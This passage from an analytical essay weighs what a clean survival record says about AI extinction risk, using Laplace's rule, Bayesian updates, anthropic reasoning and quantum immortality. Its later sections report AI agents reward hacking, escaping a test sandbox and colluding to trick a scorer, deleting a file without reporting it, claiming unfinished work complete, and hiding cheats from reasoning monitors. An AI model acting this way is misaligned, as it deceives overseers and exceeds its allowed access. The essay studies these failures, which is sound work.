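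Aircraft makers have a similar problem. By 2014 the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights, and perhaps a thousand test flights before certification could not have shown that so many flights would all be safe. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. If those months are safe, they support confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this approach for self-driving cars, called confidence bootstrapping.

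Laplace's rule also gives a lower risk over a short period. After 40 safe systems, it puts the risk of a catastrophe in the next four at 9%. But AI companies keep replacing their systems, whereas airlines keep flying the same type of aircraft. And if an aircraft crashed in its first six months, people would still be alive to ground the rest, while nobody could respond to an extinction.

### Whether the trials were alike

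A calculation with one fixed p assumes that the trials all carry the same risk, that they are independent, and that each could have ended in catastrophe. All three assumptions are probably false for AI systems.

Changes to a system, or to the conditions it works in, can make an old record much less useful. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven through autumn and winter without a failure and is about to start driving in spring. The car and the city stay the same, and difficult conditions fall from 14% of driving situations to 9%. The assessor is 90% confident that spring is no more dangerous than autumn and winter. But in their worst-case calculation, 1,000 safe situations in autumn and winter count for only as much as about 120 in spring, and extra winter driving helps less and less.

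Changes from one AI system to the next usually increase the danger, because the new system is more capable and people often give it more access and less supervision. Nobody can be 90% confident that it is no more dangerous than the last one merely because it is newer.

Systems from the same few companies also share training methods and safeguards. Suppose the 40 systems belong to four families, and each family would have been safe or deadly as a group. There are then only four independent trials, so the upper limit is 53% and Laplace's estimate for the next family is 1/6. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that we would expect a long run of successes if the software had no faults, but also if every test repeated the result of the first.

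If only two of the systems could have killed everyone, the upper limit is 78% and Laplace's estimate for the next capable system is 1/4. But we earlier put the chance that any such system has run at only a few per cent, so the most likely number of real trials is zero. With no trials, the record sets no upper limit, and Laplace's rule stays at its starting value of 1/2.

### A model with two stages

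We can split the risk from a single system in the same way as before. If k is the chance that it is able to kill everyone and d is the chance that it would if it could, the risk is

k × d

Suppose k was 0.05% for each of the 40 systems, which gives the same 2% chance as before that at least one was able to kill everyone. If d is still 90% when alignment is hard and 5% when it is easy, the clean record lowers the probability that alignment is hard only from 50% to 49.6%, and the average value of d from 47.5% to 47.1%.

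The forecast for the next system now depends almost entirely on how likely it is to be able to kill everyone.

| Chance that the next system is able to kill everyone | Risk from that system |
|---|---|
| 0.05%, the same as each earlier system | 0.02% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 100% | 47% |

The same record is consistent with a tiny risk from another system like the last one and a very large risk from a system we know can kill everyone. The 2.4% estimate from Laplace's rule is too high for the first system and far too low for the second.

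Surviving a few systems that could have killed everyone would tell us more about the risk from the next one than surviving any number of weak systems. As we saw, if one system had certainly been able to kill everyone and had not, the probability that alignment is hard would fall to 9.5%. The risk from the next capable system would then be 13%. After two such systems, the risk from the next would be 6%. These figures assume that alignment is either hard for all of these systems or easy for all of them, and that the earlier systems were not waiting to act later.

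An example from a LessWrong discussion shows how misleading a simple count of survivals can be. In it, you toss several coins at once and die if they all land on 1. Each coin is equally likely to be a safe coin that always lands on 0 or a fair coin that lands on 1 half the time.

Suppose two coins are tossed together repeatedly, and you die if both land on 1. Each coin is equally likely to be fair or to always land on 0. Your chance of dying on the first toss is about 6%. If all you know is that you have survived seven tosses, your chance of dying on the next one is about 1%. But if you also saw each coin land on 1 at least once, both must be fair, and your chance of dying on the next toss is 25%. The commenter who gave this example initially took it as support for the anthropic shadow. The person they were answering replied that the result would be the same if two 1s meant finding a diamond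 instead of dying, so it has nothing to do with observers. The commenter largely accepted this.

The commenter then suggested hiding one of the coins. If the visible coin has landed on 0 seven times, you would have survived however the hidden coin landed, so the chance that the hidden coin is fair is still 50%. The visible coin is like an AI system's ability to kill everyone, and the hidden coin is like its alignment.

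### When survival suggests a hidden weakness

In *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell (1912) gives the best-known example of a misleading clean record. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell remarks that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have helped the chicken.

After 100 days of food, Laplace's rule would put the chance of no food the next day at 1 in 102. But a man who keeps chickens as pets and a man who is fattening them for the table would both provide food for the first 100 days, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The 100 days would be real evidence that the man was harmless if he might otherwise have killed the chicken on any day at random. If he is fattening the chicken, each meal brings its death closer.

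Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, argues that our world could similarly have survived by luck and become easier to destroy, which he calls anthropic fragility. In his main illustration, which he presents only as a toy example, a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core has a 50% chance of exploding and sterilising the planet in any 100 million years. The chance that the Earth would last 4.5 billion years is then 1 in 2⁴⁵, or about one in 35 trillion. If we have been that lucky, we can still expect many millions of years before a natural explosion, but a probe melting down to the core might set one off at once, like a pin in an overinflated balloon. Turchin's real concern is that greenhouse gases could push the climate past an unexpected tipping point.

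He lists five conditions for anthropic fragility. Pure chance must have prevented a catastrophe that was otherwise very probable. The catastrophe's probability must depend on something that builds up slowly, like the pressure in a balloon. There must be a threshold at which the catastrophe becomes certain or much more likely. Human actions must be able to push the world towards that threshold in an unprecedented way. And people must not know where the threshold is. Asteroids don't qualify, because almost nothing people do makes a large impact more likely.

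The first condition is the hardest to satisfy if survival is ordinary evidence. If the explosion had a half-life of 10 billion years instead of 100 million, the Earth would have had a 73% chance of lasting this long. Survival therefore favours the longer half-life by about 26 trillion to 1. Turchin answers that all habitable planets may have needed a similar amount of luck, just as they all needed life to begin. That would make the argument work, but the evidence for it would have to come from geology or climate science, not from our survival.

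A LessWrong commenter replied to Turchin that surviving by luck does not always leave the survivor weaker. A tank that survives a dozen battles because every shot happened to miss is as strong as any other tank and has the same chances in the next battle. A plane full of bullet holes, by contrast, might still be flying but break apart under the stress of landing. Turchin agreed that fragility depends on how the danger works.

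The tank comparison holds only if each escape left no damage and the next danger is like the earlier ones. The plane comparison holds only if damage has built up without anyone knowing how serious it is, and the next strain is one the plane has not yet faced. Luck alone is no reason to prefer either comparison, so someone has to inspect the machine to choose between them.

AI meets several of Turchin's conditions. Capability builds up, people are increasing it, and nobody knows exactly how much would be deadly. But the first condition probably fails, because there's little reason to think that an AI catastrophe was very likely by 2026. So survival is not a sign of hidden fragility here. The unknown threshold is still a good reason for caution, whether or not humanity has been lucky.

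### Predictions of doom that did not come true

People also point to the track record of those who give warnings. According to *the doomers were right*, which disputes this argument, some see a long line of false prophets who thought that television would stop people reading or that coffee shops would destroy the social order. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee.

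Scott Alexander criticised the coffee comparison in 2024, after trying several ways to make it a good argument. He argued that one false alarm shows only that false alarms happen, which everyone already knew. It is just as easy to list dangers that people underestimated, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. An unbiased survey of past fears might be useful evidence, but an example picked to make a point has almost no value. Alexander saw the same fault in a story he had liked, in which the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake hardly shows that superintelligence is possible.

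Some of his readers thought the coffee argument stood for a more sensible rule, that most threats turn out to be false when their promoters stand to gain from being believed. One reader thought the appeal to past panics didn't explain why leading AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were worried. Another pointed out that people remember some successful warnings as false alarms. Governments acted to protect the ozone layer and programmers fixed the Y2K bug, so the worst did not happen, and now people cite both as examples of experts panicking.

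The argument is weak even if we accept the record. Suppose there had been 100 separate predictions of human extinction, all equally credible, and all had failed. Laplace's rule would give the next one a probability of 1/102, or about 1%. That is a high chance of everyone dying, and it doesn't yet take into account any evidence about AI in particular.

People who always dismiss warnings can also have an excellent record without being any good at spotting danger. *Rock is Strong*, Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to another of Alexander's essays, discusses a security guard at a shop that almost never gets robbed. If the guard hears one noise each night and there is one robbery every 15 years, he will be right 99.98% of the time by always blaming the wind, but he will miss every robber.

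Repeated warnings about AI itself are a better test, but a harmless outcome doesn't always show that a warning was wrong. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander describes a patient who takes 100 mg of an experimental drug against a doctor's advice and is fine. The doctor advises against 250 mg and then 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor never predicted that any particular dose would be fatal. Alexander thinks that critics of an AI safety bill in California made the patient's mistake when they complained that people had already worried about smaller models.

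People who were nearly certain that an earlier AI system would kill everyone should lose most of their credibility, but people who thought there was a small chance should lose very little. If one theory gives each new system a 2% chance of causing disaster and its rival gives no chance, three safe systems lower the first theory's probability from 50% to only 48.5%. If the first theory had given each system a 90% chance, three safe systems would lower its probability from 50% to 0.1%.

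El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, uses a longer record, starting in 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". El Louadi argues that after sixty years there was still no sustained self-improvement, no strategic awareness and no deadly misalignment that resisted correction. He thinks we should therefore make a Bayesian update towards scepticism about a near-term catastrophe.

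Laplace's rule, applied to sixty uneventful years, gives a 1/62 chance of runaway self-improvement in the next year. But the computers of 1965 could not have improved themselves even if Good was right, so most of those years did not test his prediction. Recent years are better evidence, though some of what El Louadi relied on has changed since he wrote. He took the growing human effort behind each advance as a sign that AI was not speeding up its own development. A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had been up to October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. People still direct this work, so it is not the runaway process Good imagined, but it is now harder to argue from the absence of any sign of that process.

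### Gradual progress and the first real test

The clean record is most useful if progress is gradual. El Louadi points out that AI performance has improved smoothly as developers increased computing power and data by a factor of more than a million. If each system is only a little more capable than the last, perhaps it is only a little more dangerous too. In that case, the safety of the latest system limits how dangerous the next one could be.

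That limit depends on how quickly the risk grows. Suppose the next system has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and the risk has grown by the same factor with each new system. The table gives the chance that the first 40 systems would all have been safe.

| Growth in risk with each system | Risk from the 40th system | Chance that all 40 were safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | About 1 in a trillion |
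| 10% | 45% | 0.35% |
| Doubling | 25% | 58% |
| Tenfold | 5% | 94% |

If the risk grows by 10% with each new system, the clean record is strong evidence that the next system's risk is well below 50%. If the risk doubles each time, the record is weak evidence of this, and if the risk grows tenfold, the record is hardly any evidence.

Risk can rise quickly even when capability improves steadily. In chess, a player rated 800 points below an opponent can expect to score about 1% against them. The expected score is 9% at 400 points below, 50% at equal ratings, and 91% at 400 points above. If each generation of AI systems gained the equivalent of 400 points on the people trying to control them, the systems' chance of winning would go from 1% to 91% in three generations. People who had survived the first two would have learned very little about the third.

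But if the systems with a 1% or 9% chance of winning had tried to take over, most of those attempts would have failed, and people would have known there was a problem. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who expects developers to be able to learn from their failures, relies on this kind of gradual change. He argues that an aligned system can help people align the next, only slightly more capable one, and so on. The new system is also weaker than its predecessor for most of its training, which gives developers time to instil good values early.

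This works like a proof by induction, so each step has to be very reliable. If each new system has a 99% chance of staying aligned, the chance of getting through 40 steps without a failure is 67%. At 95%, it is 13%. The odds are better if people can notice a failure and go back.

Evan Hubinger replied that he also saw this as the main hope, but that it could fail even if no single system were able to take over. A misaligned system could sabotage safety research and help design a successor that shares its goals instead of its developers'. The successor could do the same, and each step would look like a success from the outside until one system was powerful enough to act. Hubinger also thought the gap between one model and the next was growing, which would make each step harder than the last. Another participant disagreed, saying the gap had stayed roughly constant on measures like chess ratings.

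The main argument against relying on the record is that people could correct earlier systems that behaved badly, but could not correct the first system able to take over. A system with bad goals had a reason to behave well while people could stop it, and that reason disappears once they can't. Imagine a cashier who has handled £50 a day for ten years without stealing any of it. The record rules out a careless thief, but the cashier could still be either honest or a patient thief waiting for a day when there is £5 million in the till.

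*contra hanson on ai risk* adds that a new ability might be dangerous even if the earlier ones gave no sign of it. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Richard Feynman prevented an accident by warning that laboratories were storing too much uranium too close together. People were also lucky that such an accident would not have set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. The post argues that each new AI ability has involved similar luck. For instance, when language models learned to hold a conversation on almost any topic, this ability turned out not to let them rapidly improve themselves. "Luck" may be the wrong word if there were good reasons to expect that result, as there were for the atmosphere. But those reasons would have to come from understanding the new ability, not from the harmlessness of the previous one.

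The two sides can accept the same arithmetic and still disagree about whether a misaligned system would reveal that it was misaligned while people could still stop it. If it would, gradual progress should produce failed attempts and smaller disasters before a fatal one, and the absence of such warnings would be reassuring. If it would wait, or could pass its goals on unnoticed, the first system that no longer had to wait could still pose a high risk, even after a very long clean record.

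## What failures that killed no one can show

AI systems have misbehaved many times without killing anyone. These failures can be better evidence than survival of how hard alignment is, because people can observe them whether it is hard or easy, and the expected number of failures may be very different in each case.

Suppose serious incidents happen at random, averaging six a year if alignment is hard and two a year if it is easy. Let k be the number of incidents seen in a year (in the earlier two-stage model, k was a probability). The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events, then gives a likelihood ratio of 3ᵏ ÷ 54.6 for the hard hypothesis over the easy one. The table starts from a 50% probability that alignment is hard.

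| Serious incidents in the year | Likelihood ratio | Hard hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 6 | 13 | 93% |

By comparison, our survival lowers the probability only to 49.6% if e is 0.02. But the averages of six and two are assumptions. Few people said in advance how many incidents they expected under each hypothesis, so people can now disagree about which hypothesis the same record favours.

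### How often systems fail and how often people survive

A record of incidents is evidence about two separate unknowns: r, the chance that a system causes a serious incident, and q, the chance that humanity survives one. Suppose n systems have run, k of them have caused one serious incident each, and humanity has survived every time. For given values of r and q, the probability of this record is proportional to

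rᵏ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ

Since r and q are in separate factors, once we know k, we learn nothing more about r from having survived. If 20 out of 1,000 systems have caused serious incidents, the natural estimate of r is 2%, however close those incidents came to killing everyone. This is why Thomas could trust the observed frequency of eruptions.

Survival is still evidence about q, with a likelihood of qᵏ. If q were 0.5, humanity would have had about a one in a million chance of surviving 20 incidents. If q were 0.9, the chance would have been 12%, and if it were 0.99, 82%. Suppose that every value of q between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. After 20 incidents, the average value of q is

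∫q²¹ dq ÷ ∫q²⁰ dq = (1/22) ÷ (1/21) = 21/22

or 95.5%, so the chance that the next incident kills everyone is 1/22, or 4.5%. This is Laplace's rule again, with incidents in place of systems, and it depends just as heavily on the starting assumption.

With no incidents, qᵏ is 1 for every value of q, and the average of q stays at 1/2. A thousand systems without a serious incident would be strong evidence that r is low, but we would still have no idea how likely we were to survive the first incident.

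The risk of extinction from a single system is r × (1 − q), so it can rise even while systems misbehave less often. Suppose r falls from 20% to 10% in the next generation of systems, but those systems can do more damage, so q also falls, from 99.9% to 99%. The risk from each system then rises from 0.02% to 0.1%. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* describes a similar race between alignment and rising stakes.

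A high q does not mean that alignment is easy, either. People may have survived because the system was too weak to do worse, or because an engineer switched it off in time, and neither is much reason to expect that they would survive a stronger system's failure.

### Which incidents belong in the count

The qᵏ calculation applies only to incidents that could have killed everyone. If only one of the 20 could have, k is 1 and the average value of q is 2/3. If none could have, the average stays at 1/2.

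*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents described in public posts. Nobody has verified the incidents. A language model sorted them by severity, classing 40.7% as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and only 3.4% (121 incidents) as severe, meaning that they did irreversible or critical harm.

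Setting k at 3,607 would put the chance that the next incident kills everyone below 0.03%, but that figure would be far too reassuring because it counts incidents, such as the deletion of somebody's files, that could not have killed everyone. If each of the 121 severe incidents instead had a one in 1,000 chance of being capable of killing everyone, surviving them all would raise the average value of q only from 50% to 51%.

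*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a more alarming incident from July 2026. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped the offline environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to trick the test's scoring program.

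This counts as one incident rather than 1,200 because the agents were working together. It probably wasn't an exposure, because it is unlikely that any system so far could have killed everyone. So the most likely value of k is still zero, and the record of failures is almost entirely evidence about r.

### What testers have found

Much of the evidence about r concerns reward hacking, which is cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares 20 models. Each model works as an agent on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, and its score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was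 still using, then finished without reporting this.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Chance cannot explain that gap, even though the estimates are rough and the range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. How often a model cheats probably depends heavily on how its developer trained it, and at least one developer can get the rate close to zero on these tasks. This is evidence that present methods can control simple misbehaviour.

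Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found less variation in tests of hacking ability, where a model has to find a hidden "flag" without breaking set rules. Every model it tested for cheating attempted it. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI ran each model 475 times. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. With that many runs, the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be chance, so they don't clearly show improvement from one model to the next. The newer models in Gray Swan's comparison may have improved, but they faced different tasks.

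Some failures stop a model from reaching the public. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate of any model in Gray Swan's tests.

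Models can also look better on tests than they do to people who use them for difficult work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes one researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that were hard to check, the models often stopped early and claimed to have finished, played down problems, or cheated without making this clear. When asked directly whether they had completed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. The researcher would have called a human colleague who behaved this way "pathologically dishonest", but didn't think the models had coherent hostile goals or were sabotaging the work on purpose. The likely cause was training that rewarded work that looked successful.

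### Whether developers have met the hard part

Evan Hubinger thinks evidence like this does little to rule out a very hard problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he writes that if developers only had to train away easily detected misbehaviour, alignment would be no harder than building the steam engine. He worries that the reasons to expect a harder problem have hardly been relevant yet.

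He gave three such reasons in his 2024 talk. He has since lowered his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from larger pre-trained models from 5–10% to 1–5%. Another reason, which he put at 10–15%, was that further training might bring out a misaligned "persona", one of the many characters a language model can play. Developers have seen this happen, but so far the misaligned personas' intentions have been visible in the models' written reasoning, and researchers can elicit these personas with invented scenarios.

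Hubinger expects this to change as models become more capable. A weak model that plays a misaligned AI may copy science fiction villains, for example by blackmailing someone. A stronger model could base the role on its prediction of how a real superintelligence would act, and would be better at hiding its aims.

The reason that worried him most, at 20–25%, was training on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company. Acquiring resources and power helps with almost any such task, so training might produce agents that want both and pretend to be aligned to keep their goals. When he wrote in late 2025, developers had done little training of this kind. If he is right, we would have seen much the same failures so far whether alignment was as hard as the steam engine or as hard as Apollo, so the likelihood ratio between those two difficulty levels is close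 to 1.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso replies that developers correct the failures they can see. When a bridge falls, engineers apply what they learn to the next one. He says the same of "Mecha-Hitler", the name that xAI's chatbot Grok gave itself in 2025 during a run of offensive posts. The fall in cheating from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's replacement of GPT-6.1 Astra both fit his view, although outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI removed the deception or only the signs of it that its tests detect. In its post, Redwood Research also gives a 70% chance that the exact problems it describes will be much smaller within a year, but it expects similar ones to persist on tasks so hard to check that human experts often disagree about the answer.

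Correcting a failure is harder once other agents have seen it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

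These results are a problem for anyone who relies on catching cheating while agents are working. They are weaker evidence against Garriga-Alonso, who mainly discusses what developers learn between one model and the next. They also show why incidents may not be independent. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, so a hundred cases of cheating in one network might all have started with a single agent.

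Joe Carlsmith, who compared SSA and SIA in his thesis and now works at Anthropic, has criticised people for learning from failures but never from successes, which is inconsistent with Bayes' rule. In a December 2025 talk, he recalled Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose strange behaviour in 2023 made many people more worried about AI. He argued that anyone who became more worried because of Sydney should become less worried when later chatbots don't behave that way.

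A failure and the absence of one need not be equally strong evidence. Suppose each major new chatbot has a 30% chance of a Sydney-like episode if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. One episode favours the hard hypothesis by 3 to 1. One chatbot without an episode favours the easy hypothesis by only 0.9 to 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1. Five such chatbots in a row favour it by 3.5 to 1, which more than cancels one episode. If good behaviour from today's chatbots is equally likely whether alignment is hard or easy, then so is bad behaviour, and neither is evidence.

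Hubinger follows this rule when he lowers his estimate for pre-training. His other reasons could remain valid under the same rule, because he doesn't claim they predicted hidden misalignment in 2025 models. But he can't also treat those models' easily detected failures as a strong sign that alignment is hard.

Carlsmith also weakens the case from failures by pointing out that a model that behaves strangely in some situations will not necessarily do so in the situations that matter most, or try to seize power when it does. Most cheating on software tasks is far less serious than an attempt to seize power, but the two may be more closely connected than they look. Faisal reports that Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misalignment.

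A pessimist might reasonably say that the whole record is twice as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy, because cheating is still common after years of effort. An optimist might say it is half as likely, because the best models now cheat so rarely. If both started out 50% confident that alignment is hard, the pessimist would end at 67% and the optimist at 33%. A likelihood ratio much further from 1 is difficult to justify while nearly all known failures could occur whether alignment is hard or easy. Still, either update is far larger than the one from survival.

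### Failures that nobody detected

Even though everyone is alive, one selection effect remains, because the record contains only the failures that somebody detected. A system whose misbehaviour is well hidden looks the same as one that behaves well.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small-scale example, a training run in which a penalty for cheating also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not produce any model Google released. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, the model used words connected with cheating 61% less often, but features of its solutions that are associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats it left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats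 about as often as before.

If the number of cheats really rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that appeared in the model's reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number missing from it would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone who counted cheats by reading the model's reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses this example to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. It also reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to. By Carlsmith's rule, this is evidence of good alignment, but its strength depends on whether the tests would have caught a model that was trying to hide.

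Other ways of looking for cheating have gaps too. When AISI asked models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited, the models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time, in some cases perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. According to Redwood Research's post, AI reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating if nobody has told them what kind to look for. Sometimes the right test does not exist yet. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model conceal its plans. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because researchers had not yet created a benchmark for it.

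Undetected failures weaken the evidence most if they are more common when alignment is hard. Suppose that if alignment is hard, systems misbehave in 10% of tasks but hide it well enough that testers notice only a fifth of the cases. If alignment is easy, they misbehave in 2% of tasks and testers notice every case. Testers will see misbehaviour in 2% of tasks either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, just as Bostrom's fisherman could not learn about small fish by using the same net again.

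Developers can make misaligned models harder to find by training against their own tests. Suppose 100 models fail a test, and retraining fixes 80 of them but teaches the other 20 to hide the behaviour. All 100 now pass, including the 20 that are still misaligned.

An extinction would leave no one to study it, but people can still look for hidden failures. Hubinger recommends studying "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned, and developing tools that examine a model's internal processes as well as its behaviour. Because researchers know what is wrong with a model organism, they can measure how often their methods detect it. If auditors find eight of ten planted faults and 20 natural ones, a simple estimate is 25 natural faults in total. But this assumes that natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, and a capable model that is trying to avoid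 detection may hide its faults better than researchers can hide the ones they plant.

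## What quantum immortality would and would not imply

So far we have assumed that our world could have been one where AI kills everyone. Believers in quantum immortality reject this assumption because they expect always to find themselves in a branch of reality where they survive. If they are right, our survival may have been guaranteed and so show nothing about AI. Alternatively, people who are sure they will survive may already be able to conclude that alignment is easy.

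### Branches and their weights

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of several states at once, but anyone who measures it sees only one result. Traditionally, this is explained by saying that the measurement makes the combination collapse at random into a single state. The many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, leaves out the collapse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) explains that every possible result then occurs, each in its own world, or branch. Each branch contains a version of the experimenter who sees that result.

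Every branch has a number called an amplitude, and squaring the amplitude's size gives the branch's weight. If two results have amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, their weights are 0.36 and 0.64. Under the Born rule, these weights are used as probabilities, so someone who repeats the measurement many times should expect the second result about 64% of the time. Treating the two branches as equally likely would give 50%, which is not what experimenters see.

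Giving one result a 64% probability is odd when both results are certain to occur. The physicist Lev Vaidman imagines an experimenter who takes a sleeping pill before the measurement and wakes in room A or room B, depending on the result. Before opening their eyes, the experimenter can sensibly wonder which room they are in, and Vaidman thinks they should use the branch weights as the probabilities. The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Why Probability in Quantum Mechanics is Given by the Wave Function Squared*, describes a derivation of the Born rule from the same kind of uncertainty. Physicists and philosophers still dispute whether such arguments prove the rule or assume it.

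The argument for quantum immortality starts from a game of Russian roulette in which a quantum measurement determines whether the player dies instantly. Afterwards, the player is alive in one branch and dead in the other. The dead player observes nothing, so the player can only ever observe survival. The physicist Euan Squires concluded that the player should always expect to survive.

Turchin (2018) argues in *Forever and Again* that the idea doesn't depend on quantum mechanics. It would also work in a universe large enough to contain many copies of you, if you accept that a sufficiently similar copy is you. He also stresses that the idea is no reason for anyone to risk their life. Most dangers don't kill instantly, so in the branches where someone survived, they would often be terribly injured. In the other branches, people would still lose someone they loved.

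### What it costs to reject the idea

Many supporters of many-worlds reject quantum immortality. O'Brien (2025) argues in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* that doing so requires them to accept other claims they dislike. He considers whether you should expect to survive a future danger and whether many-worlds can explain why you survived a past one.

On the first question, Carroll objects that the branches where you die are as real as the others, and that a living version of you elsewhere is no compensation to the one who dies. The philosopher David Papineau thinks believers in quantum immortality rescale the probabilities too early. Players who survive a game with a 50% chance of death can be certain afterwards that they are alive, but this doesn't mean they should have been certain beforehand that they would be. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, says that if being unable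 to experience death were a reason not to expect it, people shouldn't expect to die even if there were only one world.

O'Brien replies to Wallace that only many-worlds guarantees that someone will carry on your life. He also thinks that "What should I expect?" can mean "What will happen?", which the Born rule answers using every branch. It can also mean "What will the people who continue my life experience?", and then branches without such people are irrelevant. Similarly, someone wondering what home they could give a child can ignore the futures in which they never have a child.

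O'Brien finds nothing in physics that makes it irrational to care only about the second question. To show that it is irrational, an opponent would need either a deep fact about which future person is really you or an extra rule about what rational people must value. Neither appeals to people who like many-worlds for adding so little to the basic equations.

On the second question, suppose you have survived a game that you had a 1% chance of surviving. A believer says this supports many-worlds, because many-worlds guaranteed that there would be a survivor. Papineau answers that many-worlds doesn't make it any more likely that you in particular would survive, which is the evidence you have. O'Brien points out that Roger White uses the same argument against explaining our universe's suitability for life by appealing to many universes. Papineau, Carroll and Wallace have shown some sympathy for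 that explanation, so it would be awkward for them to reject the believer's reasoning.

O'Brien also argues that "I am the survivor" is new information only if you could have been somebody else. If being you just means having your memories and character, "I" could not refer to anyone else in either branch.

This objection also affects the earlier hospital example. We said that a patient who wakes learns something about the surgeon because the particular person who went under has woken. In many-worlds, that person has many successors, and at least one of them may be certain to wake. To defend the patient's inference, we have to say that the weight of the branches matters as well as whether they contain a survivor.

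### A digit of pi and seven coins

*Quantum Immortality* (Miller and Turchin, LessWrong, 2024) describes an experiment, devised by the economist James Miller, that shows what difference the weights make. Before going to sleep, you guess the tenth digit of pi, which you don't know. During the night a machine tosses seven quantum coins. You wake up if your guess was right or all seven coins land heads. Otherwise you die in your sleep.

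Your guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and the coins have a 1 in 128 chance of all landing heads. The digit is a fixed fact, the same in every branch, but the coins land differently in different branches, so some branch will have seven heads whatever you guessed. If you wake up, how confident should you be that your guess was right?

One way to answer is to count survivors. Suppose 1,280 people play and each digit is equally popular. The 128 who guess correctly all wake up. Of the 1,152 who guess wrongly, an average of nine get seven heads and wake up too. That makes 137 survivors, of whom 128, or 93.4%, guessed correctly.

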